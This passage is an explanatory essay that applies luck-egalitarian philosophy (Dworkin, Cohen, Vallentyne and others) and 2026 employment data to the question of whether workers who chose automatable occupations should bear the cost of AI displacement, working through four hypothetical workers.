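# Should workers who chose automatable occupations bear the cost of AI displacement?

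## What the question asks and what displacement means

Displacement means losing a job, or most of its pay, because a machine or an AI system now does the work. Whether displaced workers should bear the loss themselves is an old question, but generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT, which produce text and computer code on request) has made it more pressing. Forecasters publicly named occupations they expected machines to take over, and some people entered those occupations anyway. Luck egalitarianism, a family of views in political philosophy, seems to imply that these people gambled and lost, and so have no claim on anyone else. Its main rival, Elizabeth Anderson's democratic equality, holds that justice guarantees everyone the means to stand as an equal in society, whatever they chose.

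Under this definition, a translator who keeps her clients but now corrects machine drafts for a third of her old rate has been displaced, even though she still has work. A machinist whose factory closes in a recession has not been displaced, and neither has a graduate whom no firm will hire because chatbots now do the junior work, since she had no job to lose. Official statistics use a different definition. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026* (2026) counts employees aged 20 and over who had held a job for at least three years and lost or left it because the plant closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position. The bureau's *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) put their number at 3.3 million for 2023 to 2025, 746,000 more than in the previous survey period. That total does not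 separate jobs cut because of automation from jobs cut for other reasons.

Compensation is a transfer owed to a person because of a particular loss, which makes it different from help for anyone in need. If the displaced translator has savings and a well-paid husband, she needs no help, but she may still have a claim to compensation, and the amount would depend on what she lost. A worker with no claim to compensation may still have the same claim as everybody else to food, housing and medical care. Arguments about displaced workers often become heated because people treat a denial of compensation as a denial of this basic help.

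### How much work AI had displaced by late 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month at American firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how far a language model could in principle take over or speed up their tasks, and divided the ranking into fifths. Across all ages, they found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

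Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group stood at 89% of its starting level, when it would have stood at 110% if it had kept pace with the rest, a shortfall of 19%. A year earlier, the shortfall was 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. The losses are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright, while employment is flat or rising where they use it mainly as an aid.

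Most of the gap, though, comes from firms hiring fewer young people, and little of it from young people losing jobs they had. So the best-documented effect of AI on employment is mostly not displacement as defined above. Someone who spent three years learning to program and then finds no opening has lost something, though not an existing job or salary, and several of the arguments about displaced workers also apply to her.

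It is not yet clear how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against interest rates as the usual rival explanation. But it shrinks when they control for education, and exposed and less exposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. In a short companion piece, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen trace this difference mostly to education, health care and public administration, and say they cannot yet settle what caused the gap.

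Earlier recessions give another reason for caution about attributing job losses to AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used public data on American industries to compare the employment of young and older workers in exposed industries and in the rest. By the end of 2025, the relative employment of young workers in exposed industries had fallen by about 16%. The same comparison showed falls of about 15% and 18% around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, long before generative AI was available. The episodes are not identical, since exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier ones, but the similar falls make the recent one weak evidence of displacement by AI.

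The strongest evidence that the effect is small comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven highly exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who had adopted chatbots with similar workers who had not, before and after the technology arrived, and ruled out average effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. Early-career employment in exposed occupations has also fallen in Denmark, but firms that adopted chatbots did not drive the decline. The records stop in December 2024, so they miss the two years that followed. The comparison also misses any harm that affects adopters and non-adopters alike, such as when customers stop buying a service because they can now get it free from a machine.

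More recent US data are consistent with this for one vulnerable group, recent college graduates. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked at June, July and August 2026 and found no spike in recent graduates' unemployment relative to earlier summers, older graduates, or young people without degrees. Including graduates who want a job but have stopped looking did not change the result.

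However, a null result can rule out only effects large enough for the study to detect. Americans spent between 4.1% and 6.3% of their working hours using generative AI between late 2024 and mid-2026, and reported that it saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of those hours. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) considered a worst case in which employers turned every saved hour into a cut in employment. This worst case is 0.36 on their scale, and the main employment comparison they re-estimated cannot rule out effects of up to 0.39. The data are therefore compatible with both no displacement and the worst case, which would mean two to three million jobs lost in an economy the size of the United States.

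Direct counts of jobs lost to AI vary widely. Employers announced 692,510 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 41% fewer than a year earlier, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*. They attributed 142,393 of those cuts, or 21%, to AI, up 160% from a year earlier, according to the same firm's figures as reported in 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). These are planned cuts, and the companies supplying the reasons may prefer to tell investors about automation than about weak sales. Workers' own reports suggest a much higher total. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). Across the whole workforce, that would be more than four million people. But the estimate rests on fewer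 than forty respondents, who may not know why their employer let them go, and three times as many respondents credited AI with a promotion.

By late 2026, AI had displaced some workers, but too few to detect in national statistics. That makes it easier to discuss calmly who should bear the cost than it would be after a large wave of displacement, and generous support for displaced workers would probably cost less.

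### What a displaced worker loses

Nobody has ten years of earnings records for people who lost jobs to generative AI, so estimates rely on job losses from earlier technology. Goldman Sachs researchers, whose work Fortune (2026) reported, followed more than 20,000 Americans from two generations and identified those who lost jobs in occupations that technology was shrinking. Over the next ten years, these workers' real earnings grew nearly 10 percentage points less than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of people who lost jobs for other reasons. For example, if a worker who kept a $50,000 job saw real pay rise 20% over the decade, to $60,000, a displaced worker who started at the same pay would reach about $55,000. The displaced workers also took about a month longer to find new work.

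A related figure measures the cost of starting in a declining occupation, whether or not the worker loses the job. *Declining Occupations and Career Outcomes in the United States* follows 2.4 million workers from the 2000 census through 2020. Those whose initial occupation later shrank by 25% or more earned about 5% less in total, despite working slightly more quarters. This average includes people who stayed, people who moved in time and people who lost their jobs because of the decline, so it understates the last group's losses.

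Outcomes after displacement also vary widely. About 66% of the long-tenured workers displaced between 2023 and 2025 had work again by January 2026. Among those who moved from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned as much as before, down from 62% two years earlier, according to Distribution Strategy's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. Prospects also depend on how well equipped a worker is to change jobs. *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* puts 37.1 million Americans in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, and 26.5 million of those in occupations whose members are comparatively well equipped to do so.

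The loss also depends on how many other people are losing their jobs at the same time. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which retraining places are limited, so displaced workers queue and some give up. If AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. If it takes 4.4 years, 26% do, even though the same number of jobs are eventually automated. These results depend on the model's assumptions about retraining capacity. The mechanism still matters for responsibility, because a worker who chooses her occupation has no control over how long the retraining queue will be.

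### Four workers

Four hypothetical workers lose their jobs to AI in 2026. Ana became a translator in 2004, before forecasters expected machines to do the work well. Ben trained as a programmer in 2016, when the common advice to people his age was to learn to code. Carla became a translator in 2025, after reading the warnings about translation and turning down a place to train as a nurse. Dev took a call centre job the same year because no other employer in his area would hire him.

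Ana and Carla did the same work and lost it to the same kind of software, so if one has a better claim than the other, the difference must lie in the circumstances in which each started. Carla and Dev started in the same year, when the same warnings were circulating, but only Carla had another offer. Ben did what sensible people told him to do. The official American count of long-tenured displaced workers would include Ana and Ben, if each had spent at least three years with one employer, but would leave out Carla and Dev.

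### Blame, choice and cost

Three questions about these workers are easily confused: whether they are to blame for anything, whether they really chose their occupation, and whether they must bear the cost of how that choice turned out.

Translating novels or answering customers' calls wrongs nobody, and even someone who thinks Carla was foolish to pass up nursing should hesitate to say that she did something wrong. When people say that a displaced worker "has only herself to blame", they usually mean either that she made the decision herself or that she should bear the cost.

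Those two claims also differ. Philosophers following T. M. Scanlon distinguish attributive from substantive responsibility, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* explains. A person has attributive responsibility for a choice when it is her own, so others can praise or criticize her for it. She has substantive responsibility for a cost when she must bear it and has no claim that others share it. A person can have the first without the second. Brouwer and Kloeg (2025), in *Luck egalitarianism*, give the case of a woman who is hurt pulling her neighbour out of a burning house. She chose to attempt the rescue and deserves credit for it, but it would be odd to conclude that she must therefore pay her own hospital bill. People can also have to bear costs that didn't result from their own choices, as when a father pays for the window his daughter broke.

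Because Carla clearly chose to become a translator, it is easy to miss that she did not choose what translation would be worth a year later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which a man deliberately takes up driving as a hobby when petrol is cheap and likely to stay so, and then the price soars. He cultivated the taste on purpose, but its expense may well be an accident. Carla had more warning than he did, and people disagree about whether that is enough to make the cost hers. Showing that it is requires an argument for why she must bear the cost of what she chose.

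### Where luck egalitarianism comes from

The best-known attempt at such an argument comes from luck egalitarianism, the family of views on which inequality is unjust when it reflects luck and can be just when it reflects responsible choice. Its starting point is John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), which describes people's family circumstances and talents as the results of a social and a natural lottery. Since nobody deserves these results, Rawls held that the talented may profit from their luck only on terms that also improve the position of the less fortunate. Critics complained that this would oblige the hard-working to support people who were poor because they preferred not to work. Ronald Dworkin answered in two 1981 articles by separating the results of gambles people choose to take from the results of risks they never chose, and Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen developed rival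 versions in 1989. Cohen credited Dworkin with bringing into egalitarianism the best idea of its opponents on the right, "the idea of choice and responsibility". Anderson coined the name "luck egalitarianism" in 1999 in an attack on the whole approach, as Brouwer and Kloeg note, and Dworkin never accepted it.

Ana's gift for languages earned her a living in 2004 and earns her much less in 2026, though nothing about her has changed. A luck egalitarian has strong reason to call that bad luck and to want her compensated. But luck egalitarianism's concern with choice, which makes room for Ana's claim, also puts Carla's in doubt.

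## Brute luck, option luck and the argument from choice

The case against Carla rests on a distinction Dworkin drew in 1981. He defined option luck as how "deliberate and calculated gambles" turn out, when someone wins or loses by taking an "isolated risk" they should have anticipated and could have declined. Brute luck is how all other risks turn out. In his two examples, which Brouwer and Kloeg repeat, an investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, and a person hit by an unpredictable meteorite has bad brute luck. Most luck egalitarians would have the state compensate the person hit by the meteorite but not the investor.

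Choosing an occupation is not much like either brute luck or option luck. Cohen (1989) notes in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* that Dworkin thought of the two as ends of a continuum. Examining each part of Dworkin's definition helps show where the choice of an occupation falls on that continuum.

### The four conditions of option luck

The person must have made a deliberate gamble. On a strict reading, that means weighing a risk and accepting it, as someone does when she buys shares. People rarely choose an occupation that way. They like the work, or a cousin got them in, and the risk of automation comes with the job. Dworkin must have meant something looser, because he suggested that smokers who fall ill may have gambled and lost, as Fleurbaey (2007) points out in *Egalitarianism, option luck and insurance markets*, and nobody smokes in order to gamble with their health. On a looser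 reading, a person gambles when she deliberately does something that she knows, or ought to know, carries the risk. Carla, who had read the warnings about translation, gambled even in the strict sense.

The risk must also be isolated, which most naturally means that the person could accept or decline it separately from the rest of her life. This fits shares much better than occupations. An investor can decide how much to stake, spread her money over fifty companies, and sell her shares the next day. A translator has one career, and she can't easily separate its risks from her training, her city and her colleagues. Cohen's version of the distinction drops the word "isolated" and treats bad luck as brute when it does not come from a gamble or risk the person could have avoided. Anyone who wants to hold workers responsible for their occupations has to drop it too, because otherwise almost nobody's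 career would count as a gamble.

The next condition is that the person should have anticipated the risk. This depends on what a reasonable person in her position would have expected, so a worker who never reads the news can still meet the condition. *Brute Luck and Responsibility* gives an extreme example of someone who doesn't meet it. She flicks a light switch that has a hidden connection to a bomb. She causes the explosion, but she is not responsible for it in the relevant sense because she had no reason to expect it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry has an example closer to Ben's. A student takes a computer science degree when that seems prudent, and finishes just before the technology bubble bursts without warning. His unemployment is bad luck even though he chose the degree freely.

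Finally, the person must have been able to decline the risk. Vallentyne (2002), in *Brute Luck, Option Luck, and Equality of Initial Opportunities*, shows why foresight alone is not enough. Two travellers in a storm can stop or go on, and they know that lightning is equally likely to strike them either way. Both stop, and lightning strikes one of them. Each made a fully informed choice, but neither could have changed the odds by choosing differently, so the result is brute luck. A worker choosing between two call centres that are about to install the same software is in the same position.

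Whether a risk counts as avoidable depends partly on how far back one looks for a chance to decline it. A borrower who cannot repay a loan shark may by then have no way to keep his legs from being broken, but Vallentyne counts the injury as avoidable because the borrower could have declined the loan. By the same reasoning, someone could reply that Dev could have worked harder at school or moved away at eighteen, and it is not obvious where such an inquiry should stop. How much a person would have to give up to avoid the risk also matters. A person can reduce her risk from lightning by spending her life lying on the ground, but it would be silly to hold her responsible for standing up. Vallentyne therefore considers a looser version, on which luck is brute unless the person could *reasonably* have avoided the risk.

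Avoidability also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a farmer who must accept either a 75% chance that frost destroys her crop or a 70% chance that a flood does. If she chooses the frost and loses everything, that is mostly bad brute luck, because the better choice would have lowered her risk by only five points. Suppose translation gave Carla a 60% chance of displacement and nursing would have given her 10%. Her choice then accounts for 50 of the 60 points. If her only other offer had been office work with a 50% risk, her choice would account for 10. The loss itself may not divide in the same proportions, because Vallentyne says it is not clear that there is any plausible method of dividing outcomes between brute luck and option luck.

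### Certain results, desert and fault

Some choices have bad results without involving a gamble. Knight (2012), in *Distributive Luck*, imagines a man, Tony, who keeps turning up late for work and ends up unemployed. His choices could have had no other result, so luck played no part. Philosophers often count such cases as option luck anyway. *Brute Luck Equality and Desert* adopts this usage but describes it as somewhat misleading.

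It helps to distinguish the certain results of a displaced worker's choice from the uncertain ones. When Carla accepted her first contract, she knew what it paid, so if the pay was low, that was a certain result of her choice. She could not be sure anyone would still want her work in 2026. One can consistently think that she has no complaint about the pay she agreed to but a good complaint about losing the job a year later.

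Bad option luck also differs from getting what one deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He is responsible for his own death, which is why people admire him, but he did not deserve to die. Conversely, a poor saint who trips over a gold nugget may deserve to be rich without being responsible for finding it. So Carla's displacement could be option luck even if she did not deserve it.

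Option luck does not require fault either. Eyal argues in *Egalitarian Justice and Innocent Choice* that a disadvantage can remain unjust even though the person freely chose to risk it. If people should bear their losses only when they were at fault in running the risk, Carla keeps her claim, because she did nothing wrong by becoming a translator. The luck egalitarian case against her therefore depends on the stronger view that people should bear their losses even from innocent gambles.

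### Why gamblers should bear their losses

Dworkin held that view because he thought people should "pay the price of the life they have decided to lead", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him. He measured that price by what other people give up so that someone can live as she does. A person who wants a safe life pays by giving up the chance of the gains that attract gamblers, while a gambler keeps that chance by accepting the risk of loss. Dworkin added that if winners had to share their winnings with losers, nobody would gamble, and even the people who ended up losing would be unable to live the kind of life they preferred.

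He meant this reasoning to cover work as well as casinos. A review of *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) quotes him as allowing inequalities that arise because some people choose "to work in more rather than less profitable ways". Suppose the woman who took the nursing place that Carla turned down would also have preferred to translate, but read the same warnings and chose the safer job. If the nurse's taxes now restore Carla's income, Carla will have had the work they both wanted as well as the security that the nurse gave up that work to get. The nurse can fairly object without thinking that Carla was foolish or lazy.

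But her objection depends on how the two women started out. In Dworkin's theory, gamblers have to bear their losses only if they began with equal resources, as Knight's later survey, *Luck Egalitarianism* (2013), makes clear. If the nurse's parents paid her rent while she trained, and Carla had to start earning at once, then a safer occupation was harder for Carla to enter, and Dworkin's reason for leaving her with the loss is weaker. Real workers never start with anything close to equal resources, so anyone who applies his conclusion to them has to argue that the inequality didn't matter to their choices. Dworkin also thought that insurance can turn brute luck into option luck, since a person who could have bought cover but didn't has gambled on not needing it.

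### The argument from choice

The case for leaving the loss with a worker like Carla can now be put as an argument with four premises:

1. The worker chose the occupation voluntarily.
2. She could have foreseen the risk of displacement.
3. She had a reasonable alternative.
4. Whoever takes a foreseeable and avoidable risk should bear the result.

So others owe her no compensation for losing the job.

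Premise 4 is a moral claim, so no study of forecasts or wages could establish it. The other three combine factual claims with moral judgments. Researchers can check whether a college offered Carla a place to train as a nurse, but whether she could fairly be expected to take it, if she hates hospitals and the course lasts three years, is a moral question. Similarly, they can find out which warnings about translation were in print in 2025, but not how many of them a person choosing a career ought to have read. Premise 1 has the least moral content, though people who think a choice under severe pressure is not voluntary will find some there too.

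If one of the premises is false, this argument fails to show that others owe the worker no compensation, but that does not prove they owe any. A libertarian, who thinks people are entitled to whatever they gain by free exchange, may agree that Ana had terrible luck and still deny that anyone owes her anything. But a luck egalitarian thinks Ana's bad luck is itself a reason to compensate her.

At first sight, the argument fails for three of the four workers. Ana chose translation freely and could have done something else, but in 2004 she had little reason to expect that software would take her work, so premise 2 is false for her. It also seems false for Ben, since people were recommending programming as the safe choice. Dev may well have known that call centres were at risk, and he took the job voluntarily, in the sense that nobody forced him and he understood what he was agreeing to. But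 no other employer would hire him, so he had no reasonable alternative and premise 3 is false.

Ana kept translating for 22 years, so a critic could restate the argument to concern her decision to stay, on the grounds that by the early 2020s she could see what the software was doing and could have left. This makes premise 2 much easier to defend but premise 3 much harder, because changing occupation in mid-career is more difficult than choosing a different one at the start.

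That leaves Carla, for whom the first three premises all seem true. Whether she must bear her loss depends on premise 4, which some egalitarians reject. Fleurbaey, for example, argues that a person may have a taste for risk but nobody has a taste for losing. If most workers displaced by AI are more like Ben or Dev than Carla, a government could accept all of Dworkin's reasoning and still owe most of them compensation.

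### Where responsibility begins

Luck egalitarians who agree that people should bear the results of their choices still disagree about what people are responsible for. *Fair unemployment compensation and the target for egalitarian concerns* (Cappelen, 2010) compares two views. Dworkin separates a person's personality, which includes her tastes, convictions and ambitions, from her resources, which include her health, talents and money. She is responsible for her personality and the choices that flow from it, even if she never chose it. Arneson and Cohen instead separate what a person can control from what she cannot, so for them an ambition she never chose may be bad luck.

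Cappelen illustrates the difference with two examples of Dworkin's. One man finds tap water unbearably sour and has to buy bottled water. All three philosophers would compensate him. Another man longs to be a photographer and spends most of his income on cameras and lenses. Arneson and Cohen think he may have a claim too, because he did not choose the longing. Dworkin disagrees, because he thinks it bizarre to call something bad luck when one would refuse to give it up. The first man would gladly be rid of his reaction to tap water, but the photographer would be appalled by a pill that took away his interest in photography.

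Carla may be more like the photographer than her earlier description suggests. Suppose she has loved languages since childhood and would have been miserable as a nurse. Dworkin would still hold her responsible for becoming a translator. Cohen points out that people choose which career to pursue but not always which one to prefer, and he thinks this may limit their responsibility when the career they prefer turns out to be expensive. On his view, Carla keeps at least part of her claim to compensation.

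But Dworkin's line between personality and resources does not always count against displaced workers. Cohen discusses two of Dworkin's characters, Adrian and Claude. Other people want to buy what Adrian enjoys producing, but not what Claude enjoys producing. Dworkin thought this gave Claude a claim to redress, quite apart from his lower income, because what other people want is part of his circumstances. Better translation software moved both Ana and Carla from Adrian's position to Claude's. So even for Dworkin, Carla is responsible for her love of translation but not for the fall in demand for it, and she lost her job because of both. His line cannot by itself settle who should bear that loss. Much depends on whether she could foresee the fall in demand when she made her choice.

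Where the line goes also affects how much a displaced worker should receive. When Cappelen wrote, Norway's unemployment benefit replaced about 64% of earnings, so a worker who had earned the equivalent of $50,000 a year would have received $32,000. Unemployment also makes people unhappy for reasons other than money, and Cappelen cites research suggesting that, once benefits reach a decent minimum, these other harms are much greater than the harm from lost income. Dworkin holds that justice requires compensation only for the lost income, while Arneson and Cohen hold that it also requires compensation for the lost well-being, which could mean paying some people more than they earned at work.

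Cappelen thinks that the usual defence of Dworkin's narrower answer fails. Dworkin can say that the photographer is less content than a man with a cheap hobby because their tastes differ, and that each is responsible for his own tastes. But employed and unemployed people usually have the same taste, since both would rather work. The unemployed are less content because they have no job, and if they are not responsible for that, it is hard to see why justice would require compensating them for lost income but not for the rest of their loss. This is a good objection, though Cappelen concedes that the wider answer would be difficult to implement. People would have a reason to exaggerate their misery, and higher benefits might prolong unemployment. Under the wider answer, anyone who was happier out of work would also be entitled to less than Dworkin would give them.

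His comparison concerns people who are unemployed involuntarily, and it is not obvious whether Carla is one of them. She wanted to keep her job and did nothing to lose it, which separates her from Tony. Unemployment offices usually ask why a job ended, not why the worker entered the occupation, and by that test she qualifies. But a defender of the argument from choice could reply that the choice that matters is her choice of occupation. Cappelen's reasoning about what benefits should cover doesn't help decide between these positions, because he starts with people who are not responsible for being out of work.

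Arneson and Cohen's position has its own difficulty, since it requires someone to decide which choices people really control. If nobody has free will, nobody is responsible for being unemployed. Knight accepts that Tony would then have as good a claim as a woman whose disability keeps her out of work. Cohen responded by treating the genuineness of a choice as a matter of degree. He wrote that no part of anyone's situation is wholly due to genuine choice, and that people are due redress to the extent that their disadvantage does not reflect genuine choice.

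If Cohen is right, the argument from choice reaches too strong a conclusion even in Carla's case, because her choice can only reduce what others owe her, not eliminate it. The size of the reduction depends partly on what she knew when she chose, since a person who knew more has less to complain about. Carla knew more in 2025 about what machines could do to her occupation than Ana did in 2004, so her complaint is weaker than Ana's, but she still has one.

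## When a risk counts as foreseeable

Premise 2 holds that the worker could have foreseen the risk of displacement. By the usual standard, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the worker's position, with the information then available, would have anticipated it. This requires more than seeing that any job might one day disappear, which nearly everyone can do. It doesn't require that the worker actually expected to lose the job, which would be true of very few people, since those who expect that usually choose something else. How demanding the standard is depends on how much a reasonable person knows and on what exactly the worker had to anticipate.

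### What she knew and what she should have known

Luck egalitarians usually treat careless ignorance of a risk like knowledge of it. Hyams (2017), in *When do Risky Choices Justify Inequality?*, complains that neither Dworkin nor Cohen clearly states what makes a risk chosen, and takes them to mean a risk the person knew about or was negligently ignorant of. Vallentyne (2011), in *Responsibility and False Beliefs*, holds a person responsible for a result only if she believed her choice would have that result, or should reasonably have believed it.

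The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein rejects the "should have" half of this standard. According to Zellentin's *Outcome Responsibility* (2018), he argues that a result cannot express a person's agency if she never considered it, even if others might have. Suppose one of Carla's classmates also became a translator in 2025 but had never read about AI. On Ripstein's view, displacement would not express the classmate's agency as it does Carla's. Zellentin points out that people could still blame the classmate for ignoring something she had a duty to consider, but the blame would be for the neglect, not for the loss that followed.

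If compensation depended on what workers actually knew, Carla would lose her claim because she read the warnings, while her classmate would keep hers because she didn't bother to. Anyone planning a career would have a reason to avoid the news. That seems to me a strong argument for asking what people should have known.

A worker's duty to inform herself is weaker than a driver's duty to watch the road. A careless driver may kill someone, while a would-be translator who ignores the news mainly risks her own income. The only other people to whom she might owe this duty are those who would have to compensate her, and whether they should have to is the point in dispute. It is fair to expect her to do some reading before she commits years to an occupation, but not to take as much care as someone whose mistakes could kill others.

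Tony Honoré and David Miller also prefer reasonable foresight to actual knowledge. In Zellentin's reconstruction, they count an act as a bet on its results only if the person could have found out the risks, could be expected to do so, and ought to have considered them before acting. Someone who lights a bonfire meets these conditions, because everyone knows that sparks can spread to a neighbour's shed. But if a woman waiting at the traffic lights in a vintage dress reminds a passing driver of his long-lost love and he crashes, she hasn't lost a bet, because no one could expect her to have considered such an unlikely coincidence.

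Both philosophers nevertheless think that people must sometimes answer for outcomes they could not foresee. In *Global Justice and Climate Change*, Miller (2008) imagines a man who pours waste into a river with no reason to think it harmful. When the damage comes to light, nobody can blame him, because he neither knew nor should have known, but he must normally still repair it or compensate the victims. In *Being Responsible and Being a Victim of Circumstance*, Honoré (1998) appeals to the principle of "taking the rough with the smooth", under which anyone who controls a situation and stands to gain from it must also accept the losses. If this principle applied to careers, the argument from choice would not need premise 2. Ana would have kept the gains if demand for translation had soared, so she would have to accept the loss when it collapsed, whether or not she could have foreseen it.

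This reasoning does not apply well to displaced workers. Miller's polluter has damaged something that belongs to other people, and if he doesn't pay, they must. Ana has damaged nothing, and her position is closer to that of the people downstream. Honoré's principle also assumes control, but Ana controlled the quality of her translations, not the demand for them. A luck egalitarian also wouldn't let her keep all of an undeserved windfall, so she was never offered the bargain of bearing her losses in exchange for keeping her gains.

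Honoré's own claim is too weak to support the objection. He cites the Czech dissident Václav Havel, who wrote a cleverly phrased letter asking for his release from detention, which the authorities then used to discredit him. Five years later, Havel stopped blaming circumstances and accepted the mistake as his own. Honoré thinks people need to own their actions in this way, including the results they did not foresee, but he allows that they may owe no more than an acknowledgement and an apology. Ana can therefore regard her career, including its end, as her own doing without having to bear the whole cost.

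### Whose knowledge sets the standard

The standard could be what the worker herself knew, what a reasonable person entering the occupation would know, or what an expert would know. The worker's own knowledge matters when she knows more than others. If Carla had spent a year testing translation software for its manufacturer, she could hardly rely on what an ordinary school-leaver would have expected. But a worker's own knowledge cannot be the whole standard, as the case of Carla's classmate shows.

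Most entrants cannot be expected to know what an expert knows, and experts may not agree on when a risk became clear. Miller considers when countries could no longer reasonably deny that their emissions warm the planet. Most commentators choose the mid-1980s, and he settles on about 1985, but he notes that the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change still sounded cautious in 1990. A risk may be foreseeable to a ministry of education years before it is foreseeable to an eighteen-year-old choosing a degree, because governments employ scientists who can follow such a debate. The student's complaint is stronger if the ministry keeps recommending the degree in the meantime.

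The reasonable entrant is the best of the three, but it is not obvious how closely she should resemble the actual worker. Honoré and Miller would hold people of limited ability to the ordinary standard. In Miller's example, an exceptionally clumsy man in a shop full of cut glass must pay for what he breaks. Zellentin finds three reasons in their work: people who take credit for their talents should accept the results of their shortcomings, everyone benefits from the practice overall, and even clumsy people want others to treat them as competent. The legal philosopher Stephen Perry replies that one person's wish to seem competent is a poor basis for a general rule.

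Luck egalitarians have a further reason to resist the ordinary standard. Being bad at judging forecasts is at least partly bad luck. If a man who left school at sixteen barely able to read must bear a loss because a graduate would have understood the warnings, he is being penalized for his poor schooling. Luck egalitarians would be more consistent if they asked what a conscientious person with his education and advisers would have anticipated.

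Vallentyne measures the effect of a choice from a baseline, which is very roughly what would have happened if the person had chosen reasonably, given her own beliefs and abilities. Someone who believes that smoking is healthy is more likely to smoke. If she is not responsible for the mistake, this lowers her baseline, so less of the resulting harm counts as the effect of her choice. Ben's advisers in 2016 made him more likely to choose programming, and he had no particular reason to distrust them, so his baseline is lower too.

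Vallentyne also distinguishes acting on a false belief from taking a real chance and losing. Suppose a patient agrees to a painful treatment because she wrongly believes it will cure her. She expects to be 20 units better off but ends up 10 units worse off. She chose the pain knowingly, but Vallentyne suggests that her mistake about the cure reduces her responsibility for being worse off. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses may have made no mistake. Ben's case could be either. If programming really was likely, in 2016, to remain secure, he was unlucky. If it was already doomed, he paid for his training because of a false belief, which would reduce his responsibility under Vallentyne's proposal, though Vallentyne calls the proposal very speculative.

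### What there was to foresee

A worker deciding whether to become a translator needs to know at least four things: whether AI will take over translation, when, how completely, and what other jobs will then exist. A forecaster can be right about some of these and badly wrong about the others.

A warning that an occupation may be automated is much less useful without a date, because workers can't tell from it whether the risk is near or distant. Suppose Carla had reason to believe she had a 60% chance of losing her work to software during a forty-year career. If the risk was spread evenly, she had a 3% chance of losing it in the first two years and a 15% chance in the first ten. Someone who planned to translate for ten years and then teach could sensibly accept that. If the whole 60% fell within the first two years, few people would begin the training.

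The size of a worker's loss depends on how much of her work is automated. If software translates routine documents and leaves contracts and novels to people, a translator may lose a fifth of her income. If it translates everything, she may end up correcting its output for a third of her old rate. Zellentin notes that Honoré holds people responsible only for harm of the kind that an initial assessment of the risks would have covered. Whether a modest decline in income and a collapse are the same kind of harm is a matter of judgment, but a translator who prepared for a modest decline has not obviously accepted the risk of a collapse.

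The future availability of other jobs is the easiest of the four to overlook, because most predictions concern one occupation at a time. A translator who loses her work while schools are short of language teachers may lose very little. Carla might have predicted the automation of translation perfectly and still have reasonably expected to move into editing or customer support, only to find that the same software had reduced the number of jobs there too. Most of her loss would then have come from the shortage of other jobs, which she had not foreseen.

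For the risk to be foreseeable, a worker must have had good reason to think that a loss of roughly the size she suffered was a serious possibility within roughly the time it took. A general warning about automation might not have given her that reason. She did not have to predict exactly what would happen, and people can be responsible for risks they hoped would not materialize.

### Gambling without odds

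Dworkin's option luck concerns "deliberate and calculated" gambles, and it is hard to calculate without odds. Someone who bets on one number on a 37-slot roulette wheel knows her exact chances. Carla knew in 2025 that software might take her work, but she had no probability she could rely on. An event might happen whether its chance is one in a thousand or 60%, but when choosing a career it would be reasonable to ignore the first risk and foolish to ignore the second.

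One answer is that Carla did not gamble in the relevant sense. Honoré and Miller, as Zellentin reads them, hold that a person makes a bet only if she can evaluate the risks. Without even rough odds, Carla could not tell whether the pay was worth the danger, how much to save, or what insurance would be worth to her. On this view, her loss is much closer to brute luck than to a bad bet.

Zellentin argues, by contrast, that people who go ahead despite knowing that they do not know the risks are gambling deliberately. She draws on Joseph Raz's idea of a domain of secure competence, meaning the things a person can rely on herself to do unless something unusual interferes. Outside that domain, a person knows there may be dangers she cannot assess. Zellentin's main example is large-scale geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter global warming. Nobody knows enough to say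 what precautions would suffice, so anyone who tries it cannot use ignorance as an excuse afterwards.

This answer needs some limit when applied to occupations. Everyone choosing a career knows that they don't know what the labour market will look like in twenty years. Ana knew this in 2004, but if that were enough to make her a gambler, there would be almost no brute luck in working life. Her choice also differs from geoengineering because she mainly put her own income at risk, while geoengineering endangers other people. And a government can decline to try geoengineering, but Ana had to earn a living somehow.

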